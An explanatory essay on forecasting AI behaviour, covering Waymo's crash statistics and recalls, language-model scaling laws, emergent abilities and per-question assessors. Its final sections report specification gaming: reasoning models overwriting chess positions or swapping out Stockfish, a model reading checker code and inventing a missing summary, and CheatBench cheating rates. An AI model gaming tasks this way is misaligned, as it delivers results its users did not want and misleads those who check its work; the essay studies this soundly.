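Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, now runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. A peer-reviewed study by its researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. It compares Waymo's crashes per mile with a human baseline built from police-reported crashes and state figures for miles driven. According to Human Progress, Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the baseline, 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists.

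Percentages like these depend on the human crash rate used as the baseline, which varies a lot by city. On its safety page, Waymo puts the human rate of crashes with serious injuries at 0.21 per million miles overall, but at 0.10 in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. Waymo's own overall rate is 0.01.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, has since found a smaller but still large advantage for Waymo's cars. Its study, described in Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026), counted only collisions to which police would normally respond. Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers and 81% fewer with injuries. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, though differences in crash reporting may explain some of the gap.

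Waymo has driven far enough to measure the average rate of common kinds of crash well. If the roads and software stay similar, someone who knows how far the fleet will drive next month can use the average rate of injury crashes to predict roughly how many it will have, though nobody can predict which car will crash tomorrow, or how.

The reduction in serious crashes is harder to estimate. EVwire reports Waymo's claim that, over 220 million miles up to March 2026, its cars had 45 fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, a 94% reduction. If 45 is 94% of the expected number, human drivers would have had about 48 such crashes and Waymo had about 3. With a count that small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%, allowing for chance alone. Waymo is very probably much safer than human drivers on this measure, but two or three more such crashes would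 have roughly doubled its rate.

Small mileages provide even less evidence. *Safety Performance of the Waymo Rider-Only Automated Driving System at One Million Miles*, by Victor, Kusano and colleagues, reported no injuries in Waymo's first million miles without a driver. At the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, ordinary drivers would also have had an 81% chance of driving a million miles without a serious crash.

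A bigger fleet also encounters rare events more often. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week. If its software had a defect that caused a collision once in 100 million miles, the low end of Cruise's estimate, the fleet would have such a collision about every six months, or every two and a half weeks at the high end.

### School buses and road works

In September 2025, a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. Every state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. NHTSA opened an investigation, and the school district in Austin, Texas, said it had documented 19 violations since the start of the school year, including one in which a student was still in the road. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that NHTSA inferred from Waymo's mileage that similar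 incidents had probably happened before, though regulators could not name a specific one.

As at Cruise, a rule about not obstructing traffic caused a car to move when it should have stayed still. Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. According to its recall filing, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, a car that had stopped for a bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on.

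Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November 2025 and recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) that the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. By 1 December, Austin had recorded a twentieth violation. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations had come after it. Waymo replies that it has had no citations since March 2026, which is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

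Road works have caused similar trouble. Waymo suspended freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November as an "imminent hazard", and that Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere. Waymo said the construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

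None of this contradicts the crash statistics, because a car that dangerously passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash rate. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports both the ban and the newspaper's own finding that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling.

### Why the next odd failure is hard to predict

A fleet's crash rate can fall while its cars keep failing in unexpected ways. Suppose the fleet's software has 100 hidden defects, each of which causes a failure once in 100 million miles on average. Together they cause about one failure per million miles. After 100 million miles, the company will have seen about 100 failures, enough to estimate the overall rate to within about 20%. But each defect has a 37% chance of not having caused a failure yet, so about 37 of the 100 will still be unknown.

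If the company then fixes every defect it has seen, its failure rate drops by 63%. The remaining failures will all be of kinds it has never seen. The company can estimate how often they will occur, though not what they will be, using a rule that the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out. Before any fixes, the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is roughly the share of past failures whose kind has occurred only once.

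The example makes two assumptions that are too favorable to real companies. The first is that every fix works, but Waymo's cars kept passing school buses and entering construction zones after the company's fixes. The second is that failures occur independently. Human drivers make mistakes separately, but all the cars in a fleet may run the same software, so a situation that one car handles badly is likely to cause the next car to fail too. Three Waymo cars, for example, entered the same closure near Burlingame. If failures come in groups, a long period without any is weaker evidence of safety than the usual formulas suggest.

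An average rate also applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. Waymo built most of its record on city streets before it began offering freeway rides in November 2025. In Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana says that on freeways "the edge cases are different", and engineering director Pierre Kreitmann mentions construction and police activity in particular. A year later, California banned the cars from its freeways over those two things. Waymo had named the kinds of situation that would cause trouble but had not foreseen what its cars would do in them.

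## Forecasting what a language model will be able to do

Waymo can estimate its crash rate because its cars all do one job and have already driven many millions of miles. The developers of a language model face a harder forecast. They want to know what a model will be able to do before they pay to train it, and people will later give it tasks that nobody thought to test. They can, however, forecast one average very well.

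### The average error in predicting text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Developers measure the model's error by its loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the model always gave that token a probability of 1/4, its loss would be ln 4, or about 1.39. If the probability were always 1/2, the loss would be about 0.69.

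The loss can't fall to zero, because nobody can predict every next word of an unfamiliar text. But it falls in a regular way as developers use more computation, and researchers call a formula that describes this fall a scaling law. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the one that the company used for GPT-4:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*<sup>*b*</sup> + *c*.

*L* is the loss and *C* is the amount of computation used in training. The constant *c* is the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes, and *b* is negative. Subtracting *c* and taking logarithms gives

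ln(*L* − *c*) = ln *a* + *b* ln *C*,

which is a straight line. Developers can therefore train a few small models, fit the line to their results and extend it to a large model. Suppose that *c* is 1, *b* is −0.05 and a small model has a loss of 2. Using 10,000 times as much computation multiplies the removable part of the loss by 10,000<sup>−0.05</sup>, or about 0.63, so the forecast for the large model is a loss of 1.63.

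Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI forecast the model's loss on the company's own computer code, which it had kept out of the training data. It based the forecast on models trained in the same way with up to 10,000 times less computation, and used no results from the GPT-4 run. OpenAI reports that the forecast was highly accurate. Outsiders cannot repeat the exercise because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, its training data or how much computation it used, but a forecast made before the result is still better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards.

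Low loss matters to developers mainly because models with lower loss tend to be more capable, but the connection is loose. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored in about the bottom 10% of test takers and its successor, GPT-4, in about the top 10%. OpenAI does not describe forecasting that change, and could hardly have done so from a loss curve for computer code.

### Forecasting coding results

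OpenAI did forecast some of GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask a model to write short Python functions. For each problem, a model's pass rate is the share of its attempts that succeed. OpenAI found that the average of −ln(pass rate) over a group of problems roughly followed

α*C*<sup>−*k*</sup>,

where α and *k* are positive constants. It fitted this curve to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

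An invented example shows why the pass rate is useful. Suppose a small model solves each problem in a group on 5% of its attempts, so the average of −ln(pass rate) is about 3. If *k* is 0.2, a thousand times more computation reduces that average to about 0.75, which corresponds to a pass rate of 47%. Someone who let the small model try each problem only once would see it fail almost every time, and might think the large model's ability had appeared suddenly.

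OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It recorded its forecasts for GPT-4 before training ended. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the others were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

The method works only if small models occasionally succeed. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who gives it 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of seeing no success. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once, given many attempts. It had no forecast for problems that the small models never solved, and a new ability would be most surprising on those problems.

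OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" also gives an example of an ability that remains hard to predict. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest, had collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. In one of them, Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. Anyone who extended the downward trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but it did well.

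### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, accept that loss follows smooth curves spanning more than seven orders of magnitude, but argue that some abilities do not improve this smoothly. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it simply by extending the smaller models' results. Performance stays close to random guessing until models reach a certain scale, then rises well above chance.

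One example is an arithmetic test with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero, and the score jumped at 13 billion. LaMDA, a Google model, made a similar jump at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

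These thresholds depend on more than the task. Wei and colleagues point out that better training data may lower them. A better technique may also lower them. Training LaMDA models to write out their intermediate steps began to help with eight-digit addition at only 40 million weights. A forecast of what a model can do therefore depends partly on what its users will learn to do with it, possibly after its release.

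In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come instead from how researchers score the answers. The model improves gradually, but a score that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer hides the improvement until it is almost complete.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>.

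| Accuracy per token | Average number of tokens right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

A model whose accuracy per token improves from 50% to 70% has learned a lot, but the share of ten-token answers it gets completely right barely rises. An improvement from 80% to 95% raises that share from 11% to 60%. The rise is steeper for longer answers. With fifty tokens, a model that is 95% accurate per token gets 8% of answers completely right, and one that is 99% accurate gets 61%.

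Small tests add to the effect. At 50% accuracy per token, the model should get about one answer in a thousand right, so it will probably score zero on a test with a hundred questions. In a passage that *Emergence* (2025) quotes, Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that better statistics also make alleged emergent abilities "evaporate". Quanta Magazine reports that when they rescored addition problems by the share of digits that were correct, they found that larger models did gradually better.

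### What the measurement argument leaves unexplained

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which they often aren't. A model that gets one step of a sum wrong may get every later digit wrong too. If every wrong answer were wrong in every token, a model with 80% accuracy per token would get 80% of answers right instead of 11%, and its score would not jump.

More importantly, the calculation starts from the accuracy per token and doesn't predict how that accuracy will grow. Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation in 2022. For six tasks with sudden jumps, they found that the models' loss on the correct answers improved even at sizes where the ordinary scores stayed flat. This supports Schaeffer's side, but Wei and colleagues could not use it to predict the size at which the scores would rise. Forecasting a jump requires measuring the improvement that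 the ordinary scores miss on that task and extrapolating it, much as OpenAI did for HumanEval.

Multiple-choice tests are another difficulty, because the answer is a single letter, not a string of tokens. Wei and colleagues reported several jumps on such tests, though scoring could still exaggerate them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which a hidden score rises smoothly but the test records only whether it has passed a threshold. If the probability a model gives to the right letter slowly overtakes the probability it gives to a wrong one, its answer changes all at once. But on a test with thousands of questions of varying difficulty, these changes should happen at different times, so the average should rise gradually.

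*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the explanation on MMLU and on C-Eval, another multiple-choice exam. It used accuracy and two continuous measures: the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. Changing the measure did not remove the jump on these tests, as all three measures began to improve only once the model's training loss had fallen below a certain level.

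That result is encouraging for forecasters, because if an ability appears at a certain loss and developers can forecast the loss, they can forecast when the ability will appear. But they can learn the critical loss only from a model that has already reached it, so the method can't help the first developer to reach an ability, only later ones.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these jumps as contested. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary, but a sudden change in word length is quite different from a sudden ability to do arithmetic. The scoring explanation seems right for arithmetic and other tasks with long, exact answers, but it has not accounted for every jump.

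A user may find a model's improvement sudden even when its accuracy per token rises smoothly. Someone who needs a sum done has little use for a total with nine correct digits out of ten. For that person, a model that goes from getting 11% of answers completely right to getting 60% has gone from useless to fairly useful.

A model's loss can also fall smoothly while its abilities appear suddenly. A model might learn 10,000 small skills, each of them all at once and each reducing its loss by the same tiny amount. If it learns them at different points in training, its loss will fall smoothly. A developer could then forecast the loss very accurately without knowing which skill the model would learn next, just as Waymo can know its crash rate without knowing what the next odd failure will be.

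### Predicting single answers

A model's average score on a benchmark does little to predict whether it will answer the next question correctly. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that predicting from this figure means assigning the same chance of success to easy and hard problems. A user with one problem to solve would find it more useful to know whether the model can solve that one.

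Researchers have tried to predict whether a language model will answer a given question correctly by using an assessor, a second and usually much smaller model that estimates the probability of a correct answer. Developers train the assessor on questions that the language model got right or wrong. It can then warn a user or pass a question to a person before the language model processes it.

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) uses two imaginary self-driving systems to show why it matters whether failures can be predicted. One always detects pedestrians in daylight but often misses them at night. The other misses fewer pedestrians overall, but at random. The first may be safer, because a person can take over after dark.

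PredictaBoard tests language models and assessors in pairs. It uses the results of 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and of 38 of them on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. To build the assessors, PredictaBoard turns each question into a list of numbers in four ways and trains three kinds of simple classifier on each, which gives 492 pairs. The assessors cannot see the language model's answers or its internal activity.

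The AUROC measures how well an assessor separates a model's successes from its failures. It is the probability that the assessor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Most of the 492 pairs were close to 0.5, and only a few came near 0.7.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also measured how many questions a user could safely hand over to a language model. If a user can tolerate errors in 20% of answers, the system keeps only the questions that the assessor rates highly enough to meet this limit. The best pairs of model and assessor did well at 20%, but that limit is not very hard to meet when the best language model is already right 75% of the time. They could keep far fewer questions at 10% and 5%, and almost none at stricter limits. The assessors did even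 worse on BIG-Bench Hard, which they had not trained on.

### Describing what a question demands

Zhou and colleagues got much better predictions by describing the questions differently. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or understanding other people's minds. Each scale runs from 0 to "5+", with examples at every level. A nineteenth number gives the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales. Five people rated a sample, and GPT-4o's ratings were close to the ones they agreed on.

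The scales also describe language models. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions that don't demand more on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If a model has an ability of 2 in logical reasoning and a question demands 4, one can predict that the model will probably fail and explain why.

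For each of 15 language models, the researchers trained an assessor whose only input was the question's 19 numbers. They compared it with an assessor based on the words in the question and with one made by fine-tuning a small Llama model on the full text. The table shows the average AUROC, weighted toward the stronger language models.

| What the assessor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
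| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The full text, with a fine-tuned Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| The words in the question | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| The language model's average score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ratings helped most with the least familiar questions. The assessor's probabilities were also well calibrated, differing from the actual success rates by about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks.

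An AUROC of 0.75 still means the assessor ranks one pair in four wrongly. The stronger reasoning models were also harder to predict on new benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new ones. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because their collection has too few questions that are hard enough for such models. The collection contains only text questions, so the study did not test predictions about agents that take a long series of actions.

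These figures look far better than PredictaBoard's, probably partly because Zhou's collection mixes easy tasks with very hard ones, which makes failures easier to predict. Even the assessor that used only the words scored 0.81 on familiar tasks in that collection, while similar methods rarely reached 0.7 on MMLU-Pro alone.

An assessor doesn't need to be as capable as the model it predicts, because it forecasts only whether an answer will be right, much like the amateur who expects Deep Blue to win without knowing its moves. The assessor based on ratings trained in about four seconds on a laptop processor and could not have answered any of the questions itself. Pacchiardi and colleagues also cite earlier research in which small language models predicted the performance of larger ones on certain tasks.

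### How well people predict a model's mistakes

People do not seem to be very good at predicting what a language model will be able to do. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, Nicholas Carlini found in 2024 that people predicted GPT-4's successes and failures only slightly better than chance. Vafa and others found that people who had used a model overestimated how well it would do in the future, especially if the model was large and the stakes were high.

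One reason is that people judge a model as they would a person. Someone who can solve university mathematics problems can almost certainly do simple arithmetic, but a language model may fail at it. A 2024 study in Nature by Lexin Zhou and others found that success on hard questions did not guarantee success on easy ones in the same subject, and that people's predictions became unreliable as models became more capable. In a possible example, GPT-4 scored 60 out of 150 on the AMC 12, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, but only 30 on the AMC 10, the version for younger students. Each contest has just 25 questions, so chance may explain some of the gap.

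People may also fail to notice how badly they are predicting. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a program would classify the sentiment of texts. When the researchers made the program more random, participants predicted less accurately but did not find it less predictable. Explanations of its outputs changed how predictable it seemed without making the predictions more accurate. The program was much simpler than a language model, so the experiment shows only that this kind of mistake is possible. It may well be more common with a chatbot that gives fluent explanations of itself.

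Experts have made bad guesses too. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model of about the same size that read text in both directions. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, simply by being larger. GPT-3's developers were offering a conjecture rather than a formal forecast, and one wrong guess doesn't show how often experts are wrong. But it is a reason not to treat a model's failure as a limit of the whole approach.

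### More predictable than Deep Blue?

In some respects, a language model is more predictable than Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument suggests. Hsu built a much faster chess machine partly to see what would happen, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss and many of its coding results before training finished. A language model's breadth may even make its loss easier to predict, because the loss is an average over so many kinds of text that surprises in one tend to have little effect on it.

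Many of a language model's individual answers are also easy to predict. Anyone who knows the capital of France can guess what a good model will answer when asked for it, though perhaps not the exact wording. Answers are harder to predict when the person could not have worked them out, as Vinge's principle implies, or when the model makes a mistake, since there are usually many ways to be wrong. But the work on assessors suggests that some mistakes that look random follow a pattern nobody had found before.

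These forecasts all depend on the new case resembling the old ones. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, writes that deep learning has many reliable regularities but that they typically hold only in closely related settings, whereas gravity works the same way on the ground as it does in keeping the Moon in orbit. The fall in the assessors' scores on new benchmarks is consistent with this. General scales help because they turn an unfamiliar task into a combination of familiar demands, but Wei and colleagues think that researchers probably do not know the full range of tasks that language models can already perform. A developer cannot forecast the success rate on a task that nobody has thought of, and this is the part of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument that the evidence does not refute.

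None of these methods predicts a model's aim either. A developer could know a model's loss and its chance of answering each question correctly, and still not foresee a change in its behavior, such as the one researchers later produced by fine-tuning a model on insecure code.

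## Language models told to win at chess

Early in 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told several language models to win a game of chess against a strong opponent, the same goal IBM had given Deep Blue. Unlike Deep Blue, the models could also use a computer, and some altered the game instead of outplaying the opponent.

### The experiment

Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish report the results in *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025). The opponent was Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human or any of the models. Morris reports in *Sore loser* (2025) that the models always played Black and entered their moves through a shell, a program that runs typed commands. The shell also let them change the files that ran the game. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o1-preview model manipulates game files to force a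 win against Stockfish* quotes the task as "Your task is to win against a powerful chess engine".

The researchers tested seven models between 10 January and 13 February, according to TIME. Without any hint from the researchers, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to interfere with the game in 37% of its games and DeepSeek R1 in 11%. Both are reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. But three other reasoning models, o1, o3-mini and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, did not interfere. The two ordinary language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to interfere only after hints.

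Most attempts failed, with R1 never winning and o1-preview winning 6% of its games. TIME reports that each model had hundreds of trials. It adds that the study probably understates R1's success rate, because heavy demand for R1 at the time kept the researchers from giving it as much time to think as o1-preview got.

The models' methods included running a second copy of Stockfish to choose their moves, replacing the opponent's program, and overwriting the position so that the opponent would resign. While losing one game, o1-preview wrote in its working notes that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", and then changed the position. Klein pointed out in *Sign Of Real Intelligence?* that a position the models sometimes substituted was actually a draw, because White could take Black's queen.

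A designer could have learned which methods to guard against by asking language models beforehand how they would win against a chess engine. Klein reports that the researchers also asked models this question, and the answers included using another engine and altering the game's program. The researchers were surprised that the models could predict this. Asking beforehand would not have shown the designer how often the models would use these methods.

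The frequency was hard to determine even afterwards. The Decoder writes that, in a first report, o1-preview had interfered in all five of its runs. If the true rate had been 37% then too, the chance of interference in all five would have been less than 1%. TIME reports that the rate fell during preliminary testing, and that Dmitrii Volkov, who led the study, suspects OpenAI had tightened the model's safeguards. His colleague Jeffrey Ladish calls all the percentages approximate, because companies change their models without telling users.

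### Meeting the letter of the goal

Researchers call this behaviour specification gaming, which means meeting a goal as written in a way that its author did not want. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count an act as gaming if it scores highly on the test of success but the developers or users did not intend it. In one of their tasks, a model had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the code that would check its work, found that the code checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of the missing article.

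A system can game a goal if one of its available actions leads to a result that satisfies the goal as written but is not one the goal's author wants.

Deep Blue could not game the goal of winning in this way, because its *A* contained only legal moves. IBM wanted it to win by legal moves, so every result in *G* that Deep Blue could reach was also in *W*. Its programmers never had to teach it to play fairly. If the machine had been able to edit the record of the game and had known what that would achieve, its goal would have been just as easy to game as Palisade's.

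Knowledge and access both matter. Deep Blue had no knowledge of files or operating systems, so a shell would have been useless to it. A language model has that knowledge, but if it can only reply with a move and a referee rejects illegal ones, it can change the board only by making legal moves, as Deep Blue did. The models in Palisade's experiment had both.

Limiting a program to a fixed range of actions doesn't always prevent it from gaming the rules. The first program that beat KataGo made only legal moves, but it won by exploiting the scoring rules. Still, the harm could not spread beyond the Go board.

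Deep Blue's makers also wrote the criterion by which it chose its moves. OpenAI wrote no such criterion for o1-preview's chess, and Palisade's instruction was a sentence that the model had to interpret. Ladish told TIME that training models to solve hard problems makes them "relentless". Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found some support for this when they compared four pairs of models before and after such training. In every pair, the trained model gamed its tasks more often, with a relative increase of 32% to 170%. The increase was much larger on coding tasks than on others, perhaps because coding made up much of the training. The researchers could not tell whether training had rewarded similar tricks or had only taught the models to reason more about what would score well.

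### Objections to the experiment

The word "cheating" drew criticism as soon as the results appeared. In *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, López quotes the biologist Carl Bergstrom, who calls it wildly anthropomorphic to say that a model cheats when it solves a task using the actions available to it. Rewriting the board was one of those actions. López adds that nobody had properly told the models to make only legal chess moves. If they had been told and had disobeyed, he would call it an alignment problem, meaning a failure to make the system act on its makers' values.

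Bergstrom's point about the word "cheating" is reasonable, since cheating normally means knowingly breaking a rule. But the designer has the same problem whatever the behavior is called. Almost anyone who asks for a win at chess would be annoyed to get an edited file, and the model either did not infer this or did not act on it.

David Joerg of Chess.com, whom Klein quotes, concludes that people must tell an AI exactly what the rules are. This would be easy in chess, where one sentence could forbid everything except legal moves, but it is harder elsewhere. TIME describes a hypothetical assistant that has to book a table at a full restaurant and gets one by exploiting the booking system to displace other diners. Its owner might never have thought to forbid that.

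Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested how much a prohibition helps by telling models not to use the particular trick that each test made possible. Gaming fell to nearly zero in a test where the model could reach a sales quota by recording invalid sales, but fell much less in coding tests where one of the checks was wrong. They point out that real developers could not write such precise prohibitions because they would not know every possible trick. Bostrom and Yudkowsky saw the same difficulty in listing safe acts for a general system.

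Another objection is that the prompt hinted at the answer. The Decoder reports that the researchers thought the word "powerful" might have been enough to make o1-preview interfere, and Klein writes that interference became more common when the prompt included the word. When the researchers gave stronger hints by describing Stockfish as "exceptionally strong" and "immune to confusion", GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from almost never interfering to doing so more than two-thirds of the time. The researchers kept these results separate from those without hints. They are still useful, because a designer who had tested either model only with the milder wording would have concluded that it played fairly.

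The opponent was also unbeatable, so the models could not win honestly. They could still have played on and lost, as o1-preview did in most of its games. Klein reports that the researchers answered a related objection, that most humans would cheat if they could, by saying they want AIs to be trustworthy and to help people. Morris quotes them as concluding only that recent results suggest the problem of making AI agents safe "is not solved yet".

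A similar experiment with tic-tac-toe partly avoids this objection. Malmqvist (2025), in *Winning at All Cost*, had models play a program that never makes a mistake. Nobody can beat it, but a careful player can always draw. Some models altered the board or gave themselves an extra turn. When told not to lose, models often quit the game rather than risk losing, though an honest draw would have met that goal.

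The most damaging criticism is that the study counted unexpected moves as hacks, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse the engine. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique from the UK AI Security Institute. An unexpected move could simply be a bad one, and people easily find a purpose in a meaningless move, as they did with Deep Blue's rook move in game 1. Summerfield and colleagues nonetheless accept the claim for OpenAI's o3, which a later version of the study included. That model tried to rewrite the position in 74% of its games, and R1 in 8%.

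The rate for OpenAI's models went from 37% for o1-preview to zero for o1 and o3-mini, then to 74% for o3, a later model. TIME had wondered whether the zeros came from a narrow patch or a deeper change. The o3 result suggests OpenAI had not solved the problem in general, though it doesn't show what changed in the earlier models.

### Tests on newer models

Dean Valentine tried variants of the 2025 tests on newer models in September 2026 and reported that GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable still hacked them. One was a chess test whose prompt asked the model to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *CheatBench* that this wording leaves it unclear whether the model may use a chess engine. When they reran the test with one sentence changed, asking the model to demonstrate its "chess ability with other players" instead, cheating fell sharply.

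CheatBench, their own set of tests, avoids two of the objections to Palisade's experiment. In its board games, the model starts from a favourable chess or Go position and plays another language model, so it can win honestly. The instructions also make clear that the game is a test of the model's own play. The researchers leave a clue in the files that leads to a game engine, and count calling the engine as cheating. Calling an engine is milder than altering the board, so the rates below are not comparable with Palisade's.

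| Model | Cheating in board games | Overall score across ten kinds of task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 25% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 34% | 70% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 50% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 93% | 75% |
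| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 100% | 78% |

A developer who tests a model on one task learns little about how often it will cheat at others. DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated in the board games but cheated every time in creative writing, where it could read another candidate's story. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2% of board games and in all the tests that involved preparing documents for a client.

The rates also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Claude Opus 5 never cheated in the board games with its maker's harness but cheated in 26% of them with a general-purpose one. Kimi K3's rate fell from 31% with its maker's harness to 14% with the general-purpose one. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a similar reminder to the prompt often reduced cheating a lot but did not reliably stop it, and one of the reminders made Gemini 3.8 Flash's score worse.

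Reading a model's reasoning may help predict what it will do, as reading o1-preview's notes would have, but it can also mislead. In a protein-design test, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's work but opened the colleague's file in its next step.

Phan and colleagues planted all these opportunities themselves, and they warn that a low score means only that a model did not take these particular ones.

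### How well language models play by the rules

Language models once had trouble even keeping track of a chess game. In *ChessArena* (2025), models played blindfold, seeing the list of moves but no board. Most could not work out where the pieces were, and GPT-4.1 often just followed its own last move in the conversation. Of the models tested, only o3 did reasonably well.

Some later models are much better at tactics. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) tested models on puzzles sorted by theme, such as forks, pins and sacrifices. On fourteen of the themes, GPT-5 scored 68% to 100% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 68% to 92%. None of the other eight commercial models scored above 68% on any of these themes, and the weakest, Claude 3.5 Haiku, never scored above 16%. Solving a puzzle is easier than playing a whole game, though, because the player knows there is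 something to find.

*Game Arena* (2026), which pits language models against each other, gives each model both the position and the moves so far, because some early models could not reliably read the standard notation for a position. Its prompt tells the model to play its strongest move, because designers cannot be sure how a model will interpret the word "play". Without that instruction, a model might reasonably think that it should play a friendly or entertaining game.

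### Building narrow systems instead

Stockfish is better at chess than the models in Palisade's experiment, and it only returns moves. Someone who wants good chess moves therefore has no reason to ask a general agent. Some researchers think narrow systems could also make general agents unnecessary for most of what people want from AI.

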